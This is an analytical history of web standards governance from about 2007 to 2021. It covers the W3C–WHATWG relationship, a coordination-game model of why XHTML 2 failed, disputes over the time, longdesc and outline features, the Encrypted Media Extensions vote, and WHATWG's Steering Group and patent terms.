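*HTML Design Principles* also contains a rule for settling conflicts, called the priority of constituencies. It ranks "users over authors over implementors over specifiers over theoretical purity". The rule therefore favours specified error recovery, which spares readers trouble by giving implementers more work.

*Priority of Constituencies* (Kardell, 2026) traces the rule to March 2007, when five people, including Hickson, Stachowiak and van Kesteren, drafted proposed principles after a suggestion by Mozilla's David Baron. When W3C's HTML group polled its members that autumn on publishing the principles, 51 were in favour and 2 against, with one formal objection. W3C's Technical Architecture Group, which reviews the design of web standards, added a version of the ranking to its own principles in 2020.

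Baron (2015) thought the rule was subtly wrong because a strict ranking puts any burden on users above any burden on authors. He preferred to compare the totals. Users usually come out ahead because there are more of them, but not always. Suppose a change takes one second from each of 10 million users and saves each of 1,000 authors an eight-hour day. The users lose about 2,800 hours and the authors gain 8,000. A working group would reject the change under the strict ranking but accept it under Baron's approach. His approach seems ethically better, but it is harder to apply because working groups rarely have numbers like these.

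Neither version specifies who decides what users need. The 2007 editors worked for Opera and Apple and described their principles as rules of thumb. Implementers rank third, but nobody can use a feature until they build it. Kardell, who works at the browser consultancy Igalia, gives the example of MathML, W3C's language for mathematics. Readers and authors would benefit from good support for it, but browser makers have not made it a priority and do not belong to its working group. Volunteers and outside sponsors have done nearly all the work.

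Web authors can also veto part of a specification by not using it. HTML5 for Web Designers, a book by the web developer Jeremy Keith, argues that a part designers refuse to use is as fictitious as one that browsers ignore. But there are millions of authors and only a few browser makers, so the browser makers can agree among themselves much more easily.

### A coordination game

Site authors want a format that visitors' browsers can read, while browser engine makers want to support the formats that sites use. Because each choice depends on the other, XHTML 2 was hard to adopt even for people who liked it.

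Take the author first. Let an ordinary HTML page be worth 1 to its author for each visitor. Let an XHTML 2 page be worth 1 + *g* for each visitor whose browser can read it, and nothing for the rest. If a share *s* of visitors can read it, the average value is *s*(1 + *g*), so switching pays only if

*s* > 1 / (1 + *g*).

Suppose, generously, that XHTML 2 makes a page 20% better. Then *g* is 0.2, and an author should wait until at least 83% of visitors have browsers that support it. If WHATWG's founders had all added XHTML 2 in 2004, *s* would have been about 3.8%, and the XHTML 2 page would have had to be 26 times as valuable as the HTML version to justify the switch. No combination of browsers without Internet Explorer came close to 83%, so Microsoft could block XHTML 2 by not supporting it.

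Web authors could avoid the loss by sending XML to some browsers and HTML to others, but that meant extra work for little benefit. Lawson, who called XML on the web "all risk and no advantage", considered doing this for XHTML 1 but saw no reason to, because the browsers that understood XML did nothing special with it.

The table below adds the engine maker and assumes, for simplicity, that one engine serves all the visitors. The numbers are made up, and only their order matters. They measure the change from 2004 for a site with 100 visitors, and each cell lists the site author's payoff first. Building XHTML 2 takes 10 from the engine maker's payoff and adds 30 if sites use it. If sites switch to XHTML 2 but the engine does not, users leave and the engine maker's payoff falls by 20.

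| | Engine maker stays with HTML | Engine maker builds XHTML 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Author writes HTML** | 0, 0 | 0, −10 |
| **Author writes XHTML 2** | −100, −20 | 20, 20 |

An equilibrium is a pair of choices that neither player can improve on by changing alone. There are two here:

- **Both stay with HTML.** An author who switches alone loses 100, because nobody can read the page. An engine maker who switches alone loses 10.
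- **Both move to XHTML 2.** Either one would fall from 20 to 0 or below by going back.

The second equilibrium is better for both players, since the example assumes that XHTML 2 is the better language, but neither can reach it by switching alone. An author should switch only if the chance that the engine will support XHTML 2 is above five in six, the same 83% as before. The engine maker needs only a one in five chance that authors will switch, but its developers know how cautious authors are.

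A standards body can help in such a game by announcing which choice everyone should make. The announcement works if each player believes the others will follow it, and Microsoft's failure to support XHTML 1.0 had damaged that belief.

A backward-compatible extension has different payoffs. One example in *HTML Design Principles* is `getElementsByClassName()`, a function that finds every element on a page that the author has labelled in a certain way. Script libraries already offered versions of it that worked in existing browsers. A version inside the engine would be considerably faster, and a page could use the script wherever the faster version was missing. With made-up numbers again:

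| | Engine maker does nothing | Engine maker builds it in |
|---|---|---|
| **Author does not use it** | 0, 0 | 0, −1 |
| **Author uses it, with a script as backup** | 2, 0 | 5, 3 |

The author gains by using the function whether or not the engine maker builds it in. Once authors use it, the engine maker gains by building it in. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to adopt the function, and they can get there in two separate steps, neither of which leaves anyone worse off.

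Scripts cannot imitate some features, such as video, so the author has to provide a fallback for older browsers, which takes some effort *c* per visitor. Using the feature is then worthwhile if *gs* > *c*. At the founders' 3.8% share, a 20% improvement is worth less than 1% of the page's value, so in 2004 few authors would have bothered unless the fallback took almost no effort. But the feature did not need an 83% share to be worthwhile. Each new Firefox user made it a little more worthwhile, and an author who adopted it too early wasted some effort but lost no readers.

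The model leaves out a lot, including the costs of training people and replacing tools. Most of these omissions would make XHTML 2 look worse if they were included. The model also assumes that authors send XHTML 2 directly to browsers, which Steven Pemberton, who chaired the group writing XHTML 2, disputed.

### W3C changes course

In October 2006 Berners-Lee wrote in a blog post, "Reinventing HTML", that "it is necessary to evolve HTML incrementally", a passage van Kesteren (2006) quoted with delight in *Victory*. The attempt to move the world to XML all at once had not worked. Berners-Lee explained that "the large HTML-generating public did not move, largely because the browsers didn't complain" (quoted in 456 Berea Street's *New W3C working group to improve HTML*).

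This explanation blames lenient browsers, whereas WHATWG's members would have blamed the plan. Both explanations fit the first table, in which authors who stay with HTML lose nothing. But to make browsers stricter, their makers would have had to reject pages that competitors still displayed, which Microsoft's and Netscape's engineers had feared in 1997.

According to W3C's *Reinventing HTML* (2006), Berners-Lee planned "a completely new HTML group" and promised that it would be accountable and responsive to public comments. Tim Bray, co-editor of XML, welcomed the idea. In *HTML Changeover* (2006), he admitted that his relationship with the existing group was very poor and judged W3C's recent impact on HTML to be "essentially zero". One of van Kesteren's readers was warier, noting that Berners-Lee had not endorsed WHATWG's work and that W3C might be about to write a rival to it.

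Hickson tried to prevent that. On 15 November he sent W3C a draft charter for the new group and copied people at Apple, Mozilla and Opera. Hickson (2006) proposed that the group work with WHATWG on identical specifications, preferably with the same editor. The editor would control the text, and only a majority vote of the participating W3C members and invited experts could reverse a decision. The work would succeed when two complete implementations each had more than 10% of the browser market. He expected it to reach Proposed Recommendation, W3C's second-to-last stage, in 2022.

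W3C did not give the editor that much power. Under its charter, the group would seek consensus, and the chair would put a question to the group if it couldn't agree. But W3C kept one of Hickson's clauses almost unchanged, under which it should re-examine the charter if fewer than three browser makers took part. Browser makers could therefore put the group's future in doubt if enough of them left. No other kind of participant, such as web authors or accessibility specialists, had a clause like that.

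The group started in March 2007. eWeek's *Examining the Move to Reanimate HTML* presented this as a surprise, since it had been "standard doctrine that HTML was the past". The co-chairs were Dan Connolly of W3C and Chris Wilson of Microsoft. Microsoft, the maker of Internet Explorer, had stayed out of the work at WHATWG but was now helping to run it at W3C. W3C renamed the old HTML group the XHTML 2 Working Group and let it continue alongside the new one.

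On 9 April, Stachowiak (2007), writing for himself and five others from Apple, Mozilla and Opera, proposed that the new group start from WHATWG's two specifications, call the result HTML 5 and make Hickson its editor. In return, the three organisations would arrange for W3C to share the copyright. Van Kesteren, speaking for Opera in InternetNews' *Is The Web Ready For HTML 5* (2007), argued that compatibility would keep what people had already put on the web readable for decades or even centuries.

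The co-chairs, Connolly and Wilson, were willing to adopt the text, but Connolly (2007) wrote that doing so would not settle any design question in it. He added that they were delighted to have Hickson as an editor but did not want him to be the only one.

They then put the proposal to the group. Carlson (2007) counts 88 yes, 4 no, 7 "concur" and 3 abstentions among the 102 participants who answered. Three years earlier, a similar idea had lost 8 to 14 in San Jose. The comparison overstates the shift towards WHATWG, because people who joined a new group to work on HTML were likely to favour extending it. The question was also narrower. Carlson reminded colleagues that a yes meant only that they were willing to use the documents as a basis for discussion, not that they endorsed every feature.

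On 9 May, Connolly (2007) announced the decision, finding "a critical mass of support" though "not quite consensus". The remaining objections concerned XForms and the relationship to HTML 4 and SGML. The group adopted the name HTML 5 and welcomed Hickson and Apple's Dave Hyatt as editors.

The next day, Hickson told WHATWG's mailing list that he would put every change into both organisations' copies at the same time. He wrote, "Nothing will especially change about the WHATWG". W3C had gained a draft and a patent policy to cover it. WHATWG kept its copy, mailing list and editor, so it could carry on if the arrangement broke down.

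### The end of XHTML 2

For the next two years W3C developed two successors to HTML at once. On 2 July 2009 it announced that it would let the XHTML 2 group's charter expire at the end of the year. It aimed to speed up HTML 5 and clarify its position on the future of HTML, according to W3C's *XHTML 2 Working Group Expected to Stop Work End of 2009* (2009). W3C's *XHTML 2 Working Group Charter Will Be Allowed to Expire* (2009) reported that Michael Smith, a W3C staff member, would spend nearly all his time on HTML 5 and replace Pemberton as head of W3C's HTML work.

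W3C continued to support XML. Web developers who wanted strict syntax could write HTML 5 in an XML form, which the HTML group would define in the same specification. W3C's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about the future of XHTML* (2009) also described where several parts of XHTML 2 would probably move, including its event system and an attribute that describes an element's role to software for disabled users. Work on XForms continued in a separate group.

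Pemberton objected within a week. He wrote in *XHTML2* (Pemberton, 2009) that W3C's advisory committee, which represents its members, had voted the previous spring to keep funding the group. W3C said its management made the decision after discussion with the participants. If Pemberton was right about the vote, W3C's staff overrode the members to end XHTML 2, whereas in 2004 the staff had cited a non-binding poll as a reason not to extend HTML.

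He also denied that XHTML 2 needed browser makers. A server could translate a page into something that browsers understood, or a script could do so after the page arrived. PHP, a language for programming web servers, had succeeded without browser support. This is a good reply to the coordination argument, because an author who translates pages can switch alone. But such a server still sends HTML to the reader, so XHTML 2 would have become a tool for preparing pages, and the browser makers' HTML would have remained the language of the web.

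### Whether XHTML 2 would have failed anyway

Several people who followed the contest thought XHTML 2 had failed because of its own flaws. *An Unofficial Q&A about the Discontinuation of the XHTML2 WG* (Sivonen, 2009) called it "already dead for all practical purposes" because it was incompatible with existing pages and offered no compelling new features. None of the five leading browsers had implemented it. Sivonen disclosed at the start of the Q&A that he was paid to work on HTML 5. Jeffrey Zeldman, a web designer who was not a committed supporter of HTML 5, reached a similar conclusion. *HTML 5 is a mess. Now what?* (Zeldman, 2009) said the decision to start over had "doomed" XHTML 2 because developers would not adopt a language that broke all existing websites.

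The dates support them. W3C published the first draft of XHTML 2 in August 2002, almost two years before WHATWG existed, and the major browser makers did not take it up in that time. Internet Explorer could not read XHTML 1.0 sent as XML, and Sivonen reported that this was still true in 2009. WHATWG cannot have caused either failure. In the passages that others quoted from his 2006 post, Berners-Lee gave the reason that authors had not moved, and he did not mention competition from WHATWG.

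XHTML 2 would very probably have failed as a language for public web pages whatever WHATWG did. Microsoft showed no interest in it. Staff of Opera and of Netscape's parent had helped to edit it, and without WHATWG as a place to take their ideas, some browser makers might have implemented it, but their combined market share was far too small to persuade web authors to use it. Parts of XHTML 2 succeeded elsewhere. Pemberton listed XForms, used in government websites and in the OpenDocument format for office files, and the role attribute, used in W3C's accessibility work.

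XHTML 2 could have failed without WHATWG's draft replacing it. W3C could have written its own successor to HTML 4.01, as one of van Kesteren's readers expected. Or the web could have gone without a new version of HTML while Microsoft and Macromedia supplied the missing features in their own formats, an outcome Opera and Mozilla had warned about in 2004.

Unlike a new W3C text, WHATWG's draft already had three years of work behind it in 2007 and specified the error handling that HTML 4.01 had left out. Its sponsors were also implementing it in their browsers. By July 2009, according to Sivonen, Firefox, Opera, Safari, Internet Explorer and Google's new browser, Chrome, had all implemented "bits and pieces" of HTML 5. Microsoft had shipped plenty of features in the 1990s that never became standards, so the lesson in Mark Pilgrim's book *HTML5*, that "the ones that win are the ones that ship",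 is too simple. Three competing browser makers had also agreed on WHATWG's features, and web authors could try them without losing readers who used Internet Explorer.

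## 2009 to 2017: two HTML standards and the disputes over who decides

When W3C gave up XHTML 2 in 2009, it and WHATWG were publishing nearly the same HTML text, both edited by Hickson, who had moved from Opera to Google. But at W3C, anyone in the HTML group who disagreed with Hickson could appeal to the group's chairs and then, through a formal objection, to Berners-Lee, the Director.

Hickson had openly disliked this procedure. In July 2008 a member of W3C's group suggested that ignoring consensus would make Hickson unfit to be its editor. Hickson replied that he had "no intention of developing HTML5 based on consensus" and would weigh technical arguments regardless of how many people held them. He offered to step down if the group wanted someone else, but stayed for almost four more years.

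### One editor under two sets of rules

The two texts diverged when W3C's group overruled Hickson and he kept his own wording at WHATWG. By about mid-2011, Steve Faulkner, an accessibility consultant in W3C's group, had found nine deliberate differences that affected disabled users, which he listed in TPGi's *HTML5 Accessibility Chops*. For example, WHATWG's version lacked a section on making `canvas` drawings accessible, and it let HTML emails omit text alternatives for images.

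Faulkner thought Hickson had acted in bad faith by taking part in W3C's decisions and then publishing a different text when he lost. Bijan Parsia, replying under the article, saw nothing in the two groups' arrangement that required their texts to match at every point. He added that a decision is hardly a consensus if somebody objects strongly enough to publish a rival version. Parsia seems right that Hickson had not promised to keep the texts identical. But Faulkner also asked which users, authors or implementers benefited from having two versions, and Parsia's only answer was that it helped people who wanted their position to win.

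### The Living Standard

On 19 January 2011, Hickson announced in *HTML is the new HTML5* that WHATWG would drop the "5" and treat its specification as a "living standard". Editors would change it continuously, without version numbers or formal calls for comments or implementations. Hickson said the group had in practice worked this way for years. WHATWG had planned to finish HTML5 in 2011 and publish a snapshot in 2012, but demand for new features was so high that it would have had to keep adding to HTML before it could call HTML5 complete.

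The case for a Living Standard follows from how browser makers treat errors in a specification. If a rule turns out to break existing pages, they will ignore the rule. A finished standard then describes something that no browser does, whereas an editor can correct a living one. (The corrections were not always quick. In 2012 Hickson admitted to being about six months behind on bugs.)

Many of the 152 comments under the announcement were hostile. One reader argued that people need to cite a specification in contracts and product descriptions, so its content has to stay the same. Another worried about writing a browser that complied with the standard on Tuesday and no longer did by Thursday. An Opera employee answered that browser makers "have no use for snapshots", because they always work from the latest text, and that features already in browsers would not change radically. This is a fair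 answer for features that every browser supports, but it offers much less to an author who has started using a new element that the editor may still remove.

Patents were another reason to want a fixed text. Lawson and Foliot noted in *HTML as a Living Standard* that W3C's version came under its royalty-free patent policy. A document without a final version never becomes a Recommendation, so that policy could not cover it.

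### The time element, October to December 2011

The `time` element gives software a precise version of a date that people read in ordinary words. This example is adapted from HTML5 Doctor, a site for web authors:

```
<time datetime="2011-10-05T09:00Z">9am on October 5</time>
```

A calendar program can use the value in `datetime`, and a conformance checker can check whether it is a valid date. Another attribute, `pubdate`, identified an article's publication date.

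In late October 2011 Hickson replaced `time` with a general element, `data`. He argued that few people used `time` to style dates or to mark publication dates, and that its remaining use, attaching a machine-readable value to text, applied to many things besides dates. Lawson, in *Goodbye HTML5 &lt;time&gt;, hello &lt;data&gt;!*, called this a bad decision. Reddit, GitHub and the Boston Globe were using `time`, and so was the default WordPress theme, which had 2.6 million installations. A checker also could not validate dates inside `data`, which accepts anything.

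The objectors used W3C's procedure:

- **30 October.** Faulkner asked W3C's HTML group to reverse the change, and two other members supported the request. One reply on the mailing list defended Hickson, pointing out that the proposal had been open for three months and had drawn many comments.
- **3 November.** The chairs ordered Hickson to restore the element by 8 November, or W3C's staff would do it. Cotton (2011), a Microsoft employee writing for the chairs, explained that the proposal had probably gone into the wrong category of the bug tracker, so the group had never received notice of it. HTML5 was at Last Call, when removing a feature required notice.
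- **10 November.** The deadline had passed, and Smith (2011), of W3C's staff, restored an earlier version of the whole document. This also undid the fixes for 26 unrelated bugs, which Ruby, in *Re*, asked him to put back.
- **18 November.** Faulkner (2011) reported that `time` was back in WHATWG's text as well.
- **9 December.** The chairs withdrew their demand for the old `time` element, having seen little opposition to an improved one. According to Ruby (2011), they still required W3C's text to keep `pubdate` and leave out `data`.

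In Creative Bloq's *Ian Hickson responds over HTML5 getting 'time' element back*, Hickson dismissed the complaint that he had overstepped his powers, calling it "just W3C bureaucracy". He said the feedback had shown him that most people were not using `time` as the specification defined it. He said they had assumed it did what they wanted, which was closer to `data` with a syntax for dates. The new version of `time` followed a proposal by Tantek Çelik. In *The return of &lt;time&gt;*, Lawson was pleased that it would have features he had been requesting since 2009.

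The chairs could change only W3C's copy. Web authors got the element back at WHATWG by persuading Hickson, the editor, with good evidence that people were using it. The chairs' order may have helped by keeping the question open and embarrassing him a little, but he denied paying it much attention.

### The split of 2012

In March 2012 the chairs threatened to have staff reverse another change. On 23 April Stachowiak (2012), writing for the chairs, announced that W3C was looking for new editors to take HTML5 to Recommendation. Hickson had asked for this so that he could concentrate on what came after HTML5. The chairs encouraged both sets of editors to avoid contradicting each other, but left each free to make its own changes.

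WHATWG also set up a W3C Community Group that day. This informal forum, hosted by W3C, gave WHATWG a way to collect patent commitments for features that W3C's HTML5 would not cover. Roselli, in *WHATWG as W3C Community Group in Name Only*, had hoped the group would give more people a say, but Hickson wrote that it would have "basically no effect" on how WHATWG operated.

On 19 July Hickson told WHATWG's mailing list that the goals of the two organisations had "diverged a bit". W3C wanted a snapshot produced under its formal process, while WHATWG wanted the "canonical description of HTML", which meant fixing bugs, adding features when they became necessary and viable, and keeping track of what browsers did. He hoped that WHATWG would now work as fast as it had before 2007. In an exercise they called "operation convergence", staff had to copy every open bug report so that each organisation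 had its own set.

Faulkner, who later became one of W3C's HTML editors, disputed the word "canonical" and replied that it was not for browser vendors to decide "what is good authoring practise". Hickson, as quoted by Reschke, answered that he had meant only that WHATWG's highest priority was to describe what is implemented, not what anyone wishes were implemented. This is a good argument for following WHATWG on how a browser engine should parse a page. But an HTML standard also contains rules for page authors, such as when a picture needs a text alternative, and those rules can't be decided by looking at what browsers do.

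WHATWG promised on its wiki to keep its requirements the same as W3C's unless W3C showed "any serious lapses in judgement". Faulkner replied that W3C could make the same promise about WHATWG, which was why the two texts had diverged.

### What W3C wanted from a finished text

W3C declared the definition of HTML5 complete in December 2012. Its chief executive, Jeff Jaffe, said in the announcement that businesses now knew "what they can rely on for HTML5 in the coming years". After almost two more years of testing, HTML5 became a Recommendation on 28 October 2014. W3C reported royalty-free licensing commitments from over sixty companies and a suite of more than 100,000 tests. It published HTML 5.1 in November 2016 and HTML 5.2 in December 2017.

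Jaffe made the fullest case for a formal process earlier in 2014, in W3C's *Decision by consensus or by informed editor; which is better?*. He argued that browser makers can simply talk to an editor, but that many others who depend on the standard need fixed comment periods and somebody independent to appeal to, because even the best editors make mistakes. These others include procurement officers, textbook authors, people with disabilities and bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. Jaffe also worried that a few related companies might have both the resources to write a standard and the market power to enforce it.

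He admitted this was slow. HTML had gone fifteen years between Recommendations, and WHATWG was better at correcting errors in a published text. W3C had begun to drop unnecessary steps and to split large specifications into modules.

Hickson thought W3C's appeals made decisions worse, arguing in a 2014 message that anyone who loses at one level goes to the next until they tire, so the people with "the most time to waste" win. If nobody tires, Berners-Lee decides. This is partly true, and Parsia had made a similar point in 2011, calling both organisations benevolent dictatorships. But Berners-Lee heard appeals against other people's decisions, while an objector at WHATWG had to persuade the person who had made the decision.

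### The quarrel over copying

WHATWG's licence allowed W3C to copy its text, but Hickson wanted credit and equal treatment. In a 2011 e-mail, which van Kesteren republished in *WHATWG, W3C, and HTML*, Hickson complained that W3C's publicity about HTML never mentioned WHATWG, although W3C now seemed to benefit financially from WHATWG's work. He said it had taken more than a year to persuade W3C to allow a note in its copy that WHATWG's text was available under a more liberal licence.

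WHATWG's licence allowed W3C to copy its text, but W3C's own licence was more restrictive. In *Response from Jeff Jaffe on copyright* (van Kesteren, 2012), Jaffe did not oppose a more open licence "per se" and acknowledged that many web developers wanted one, but he said W3C would loosen its terms only where there was consensus. W3C's position was awkward because it presented its version as the authoritative HTML while WHATWG did much of the work and browser makers followed WHATWG's version.

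After the split, W3C's editors maintained a text derived from WHATWG's, and WHATWG's editors called it a fork. The two groups also duplicated some work. In *Operation convergence*, web developer Tumath describes how both groups separately discussed his proposal to delay loading images. W3C's editors put it off to a later specification, where another W3C group took it up. WHATWG debated the details and then waited for browser makers to comment.

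### The outline algorithm

HTML has six ranks of heading, from `h1` to `h6`. Blind readers often use headings to find their way around a page, since a screen reader (software that reads the page aloud) can announce each heading with its rank. WHATWG's text contained an "outline algorithm" that worked out a heading's rank from how deeply its section was nested. Under that algorithm, an author could write:

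```
<h1>Gardening</h1>
<section>
  <h1>Roses</h1>
  <section>
    <h1>Pruning</h1>
  </section>
</section>
```

"Roses" would count as a second-level heading and "Pruning" as a third-level one. The author could move a section to another page without renumbering anything.

W3C's text warned that no graphical browser or assistive software was known to implement the algorithm natively. It advised authors to show the structure through heading ranks, in this case `h2` for "Roses" and `h3` for "Pruning". If an author relied on the algorithm instead, the page's code would look well organised, but a blind reader might hear three headings of the same rank.

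Lawson used this example in November 2017, when he became one of W3C's HTML editors. In *Editing the W3C HTML5 spec*, he said browser makers worked from WHATWG's specification and should continue to do so, because they needed its detailed algorithms. He described that specification as "future-facing", with many ideas still in development, and thought W3C's snapshot of what already worked was more useful to people writing websites.

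Domenic Denicola, an editor of WHATWG's text, replied that the post contained "a lot of inaccuracies". He said that WHATWG's working rules did not allow it to use the standard to try out ideas, and that Lawson had misunderstood the algorithm, which advised authors on structuring their pages and required nothing of browsers. Denicola agreed that the advice was bad, but said that adding a warning that browsers had not implemented it was the wrong fix. He said WHATWG had a better one planned, among 654 open issues, and invited Lawson to help.

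Denicola may well have been right about the algorithm's formal status, but Lawson had the stronger practical argument. WHATWG's editor had justified its authority by saying that its text described what was implemented, yet the text gave web authors advice that depended on software nobody had built. W3C's text had the more useful advice in 2017. Lawson's post also shows that this did little for W3C as a standards body, because one of W3C's own editors accepted that browser makers implemented WHATWG's text.

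### The longdesc attribute

The dispute over `longdesc` tested W3C's power over a browser maker. HTML 4 had included the attribute, which links a picture to a detailed description:

```
<img src="graph.png" alt="Drinks are getting sweeter"
     longdesc="graph.html">
```

The `alt` text is a short substitute for the picture. The page at `graph.html` might give all the numbers in the graph for readers who cannot see it.

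On 11 August 2010 the chairs of W3C's HTML group decided to leave `longdesc` out of HTML5. They chose the proposal that had drawn the weakest objections. Burningbird, a web writer's blog, called the decision highly controversial because the chairs had gone against their own accessibility task force. Some other standards also required sites to use the attribute where appropriate to comply with the law. Carlson (2010) reported that the chairs were willing to reopen the question if someone brought use cases that specifically needed `longdesc`, evidence that correct use was growing rapidly, or evidence of widespread implementation.

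Supporters came back with use cases, and the task force developed `longdesc` as a separate extension to HTML. In August 2014 Apple's *Formal Objection to advancing the HTML Image Description document along the REC track* argued that authors who replaced a picture would forget to update a description stored elsewhere. Fewer than 1% of images had the attribute, and fewer than 1% of those had a usable value, or less than one image in 10,000. Authors could instead describe the picture in the text beside it or add an ordinary link. Apple also said engine makers had reached no consensus in favour of `longdesc`, and warned of "consensus by exhaustion".

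Berners-Lee and three W3C staff rejected every point on 28 October 2014, the day HTML5 became a Recommendation. W3C replied that the first figure was irrelevant because most images need no long description. It said many of the useless values came from badly configured software and were concentrated on particular sites, which readers could learn to avoid. It also argued that an ordinary link did not tell a blind reader in advance that it led to a description of the picture. American publishers had been asking for the attribute since 2011, and W3C said support in major browsers had grown. It also cited the 2007 principle that users' needs come before implementers'.

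W3C was right about the first figure, but its answer to the second was weaker. If 99 out of 100 descriptions are useless, most readers will probably stop checking for them, even if a careful reader could work out which sites to trust. But none of Apple's alternatives identified a description as clearly as `longdesc` did.

Apple lost the formal dispute, and `longdesc` became a Recommendation on 26 February 2015. Nevile and Sadecki (2015) wrote in *HTML5 Image Description Extension (longdesc)* that browsers "must make the link available to all users". In August 2016, after the editors of HTML 5.1 had added the attribute to the draft, W3C's own group removed it. Bateman (2016), of Microsoft, explained for the chairs that the main standard should not absorb extensions that were already Recommendations. Deschamps (2022) later found that HTML listed `longdesc` as obsolete while the attribute's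 own Recommendation still stood, and asked which to follow. Watson (2022) replied in January 2022 that there was "almost no support" for it in browsers or screen readers, though she had last tested it in June 2021.

### The vote on Encrypted Media Extensions

In 2017 W3C approved Encrypted Media Extensions (EME) through its formal process, a result most browser makers wanted. EME is an interface that lets web pages play encrypted video with the help of decryption software. Netflix and similar services use it for films protected by digital rights management (DRM), which restricts copying. Before EME, viewers had to install plug-ins to watch them.

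The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group and W3C member, opposed EME. It was willing to drop its opposition if W3C's members agreed to limit their use of DRM laws in connection with EME. Such laws can expose security researchers to legal action for breaking the protection, even when they are only looking for flaws. W3C did not adopt this condition, and Berners-Lee approved EME in July 2017. EFF appealed, arguing that W3C had never put the proposed agreement to its members.

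An appeal needed the support of more than 5% of members to go to a vote, and Mercier (2017), of W3C's staff, reported that EFF's had enough. Members voted on whether to uphold Berners-Lee's decision, but the agreement was not on the ballot. W3C (2017) announced the result on 18 September: 108 members supported Berners-Lee, 57 opposed him and 20 abstained. InfoQ (2017) reported that 58.4% of members supported him, but that is a share of the 185 ballots. W3C had more than 400 members, so about a quarter voted in favour. EFF resigned on the day the result was announced.

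The supporters included Microsoft, Netflix, NBCUniversal and the trade associations of the film and recording industries. Google, Apple and Mozilla had also worked on EME, and most browsers already implemented it. A vote against EME would have denied it W3C's endorsement but would not have removed it from any browser. Jaffe had presented formal consensus as a protection against a few powerful companies, but it gave little protection here because the browser makers and a large part of the membership wanted the same thing.

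EFF got an appeal and a published vote count, neither of which WHATWG offered. But W3C published only the totals, so outsiders could not check how each browser maker had voted. Techdirt's *EFF Resigns From W3C After DRM In HTML Is Approved In Secret Vote* (2017) criticised the secrecy. W3C had earlier defended confidentiality among members as a way to let them speak frankly.

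## 2017 to 2021: company control, patent terms and the W3C settlement

Ten weeks after W3C's members voted on EME, the makers of the four leading browser engines, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, signed a contract that gave them formal control of WHATWG. The *Steering Group Agreement* (2017), dated 30 November, makes the four companies a Steering Group with "final say in all matters regarding the WHATWG". The 2004 charter had left it unclear whether WHATWG's members could overrule the editor, but the agreement made clear that they could.

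### Who can join and how they vote

An organisation can join the Steering Group only if it "develops" one of the core browser engines and widely distributes products built on it. This excludes publishers, web designers, accessibility groups, governments and companies like Netflix, however much they depend on HTML. They can contribute to the standards for free, but they have no vote. WHATWG announced the new structure in *Further working mode changes*, where it said it could invite another company if a further engine won significant "mindshare and market share".

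The group can have three to seven members. Existing members must agree unanimously to admit a new one, to amend the agreement or to change WHATWG's principles or legal structure. They can expel a member if all the others agree. They may not reject a qualified applicant "for any anticompetitive purpose", but they also decide unanimously who is qualified.

For other decisions the group looks for consensus, which can be tacit: if nobody keeps up a serious objection, the proposal goes ahead. Any member can demand a vote instead, and the proposal then needs two thirds of everyone entitled to vote. Two thirds of four is 2.67, so three companies must vote in favour. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The numbers for each permitted size of the group are:

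| Members | Votes needed to pass | Votes that can block |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 |

With four members, no company can block an ordinary decision alone, but any two can. Each company does have a veto over new members.

Under the agreement, each company appoints a representative to look after its own interests, and the members owe no fiduciary duty (a legal duty to act for someone else's benefit) to one another or to WHATWG's contributors. The agreement also excludes liability, and if a court set that clause aside, one party could owe another at most $100.

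### Opera has no seat and Microsoft keeps one

Opera helped to found WHATWG and employed its first editor. In 2013 it gave up its own engine, Presto, and rebuilt its browser on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome. Because it no longer had its own engine, Opera did not meet the test for membership in 2017.

In 2019 Microsoft was also moving Edge, the successor to Internet Explorer, to Chromium. Microsoft still has its seat, and WHATWG currently lists Diego González as the company's representative. The other three representatives are Anne van Kesteren for Apple, Chris Wilson for Google and Tantek Çelik for Mozilla. All three took part in earlier disputes over HTML on behalf of other companies, van Kesteren for Opera, and Wilson and Çelik for Microsoft.

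Whether Microsoft still passes the test depends on what "develops" means. Contributing code to Chromium may be enough, because the definition does not require a company to own its engine or be its main developer. On that reading Opera could also qualify, if it contributed enough and the members considered its browser widely distributed. On a stricter reading Microsoft no longer qualifies, but it would not lose its membership automatically. The agreement's only procedure for removing a member that stops meeting the test is a unanimous vote by the other members.

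Apple, Google and Mozilla also have a practical reason not to hold such a vote. Without Microsoft, the group would have three members, the minimum. If one more left and nobody replaced it within 70 days, the agreement would end. WHATWG's standards could continue "under some other structure, or no structure", but the companies would have to negotiate again.

Microsoft's seat also changes the balance of votes. Apple and Mozilla could outvote Google in a group of three, but in a group of four, Google and Microsoft, which now depend on the same engine, can together block anything that needs a vote. The agreement treats a company and its subsidiaries as one member, but has no such rule for separate companies that share an engine. Google and Microsoft may not vote together, because their interests still differ in many ways, but the membership test no longer ensures that each vote represents a different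 engine.

### The patent policy

Microsoft had said it stayed out of WHATWG because the group had no patent policy, although SuikaWiki notes that Microsoft employees sent comments to the mailing list. The reason was plausible, because W3C's patent policy did not cover a Living Standard. Microsoft presumably worried about this more than Mozilla did, because it had many patents that it might give away by contributing and was rich enough to be worth suing over other companies' patents.

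Engineers and lawyers from the four companies spent about a year on the new terms, according to WHATWG. Under the policy they wrote, anyone who contributes text makes a binding promise to license, royalty-free, any patents that cover that text. Companies that join a workstream, WHATWG's term for the work on one standard, make a broader commitment that also covers text written by others. Their lawyers need a fixed text to check, so the editor publishes a dated Review Draft about every six months.

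Suppose a Google engineer proposes a new element in March and the editor includes it in June's Review Draft. Google's promise to license its patents on the element takes effect in March, although WHATWG's *Workstream Policy* lets a contributor withdraw a contribution within 45 days. Apple belongs to the HTML workstream but had no part in the proposal. It has a set period to review the June draft and name any patent it refuses to license. If it names none, its patents on the element also become free to use. If it names one, the editor visibly marks the affected text.

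*DRAFT W3C Patent Policy, based on WHATWG IPR Policy*, an unofficial adaptation, indicates what conditions a patent owner can attach to a licence. The owner cannot charge for the licence, but may limit it to what the specification requires, ask for a free licence in return, and suspend the licence of anyone who sues the owner over patents essential to the same specification.

WHATWG had found a way to keep changing its standard while tying patent commitments, which need a fixed text, to snapshots of it. Lawyers use the snapshots, while web developers and browser makers use the Living Standard. In 2018 Denicola's *First set of Review Drafts published* announced the first five snapshots and told readers with no interest in patents to skip the post. The patent policy has the same gap as W3C's, because it doesn't bind patent owners who never sign the agreement.

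### What a change to the standard needs

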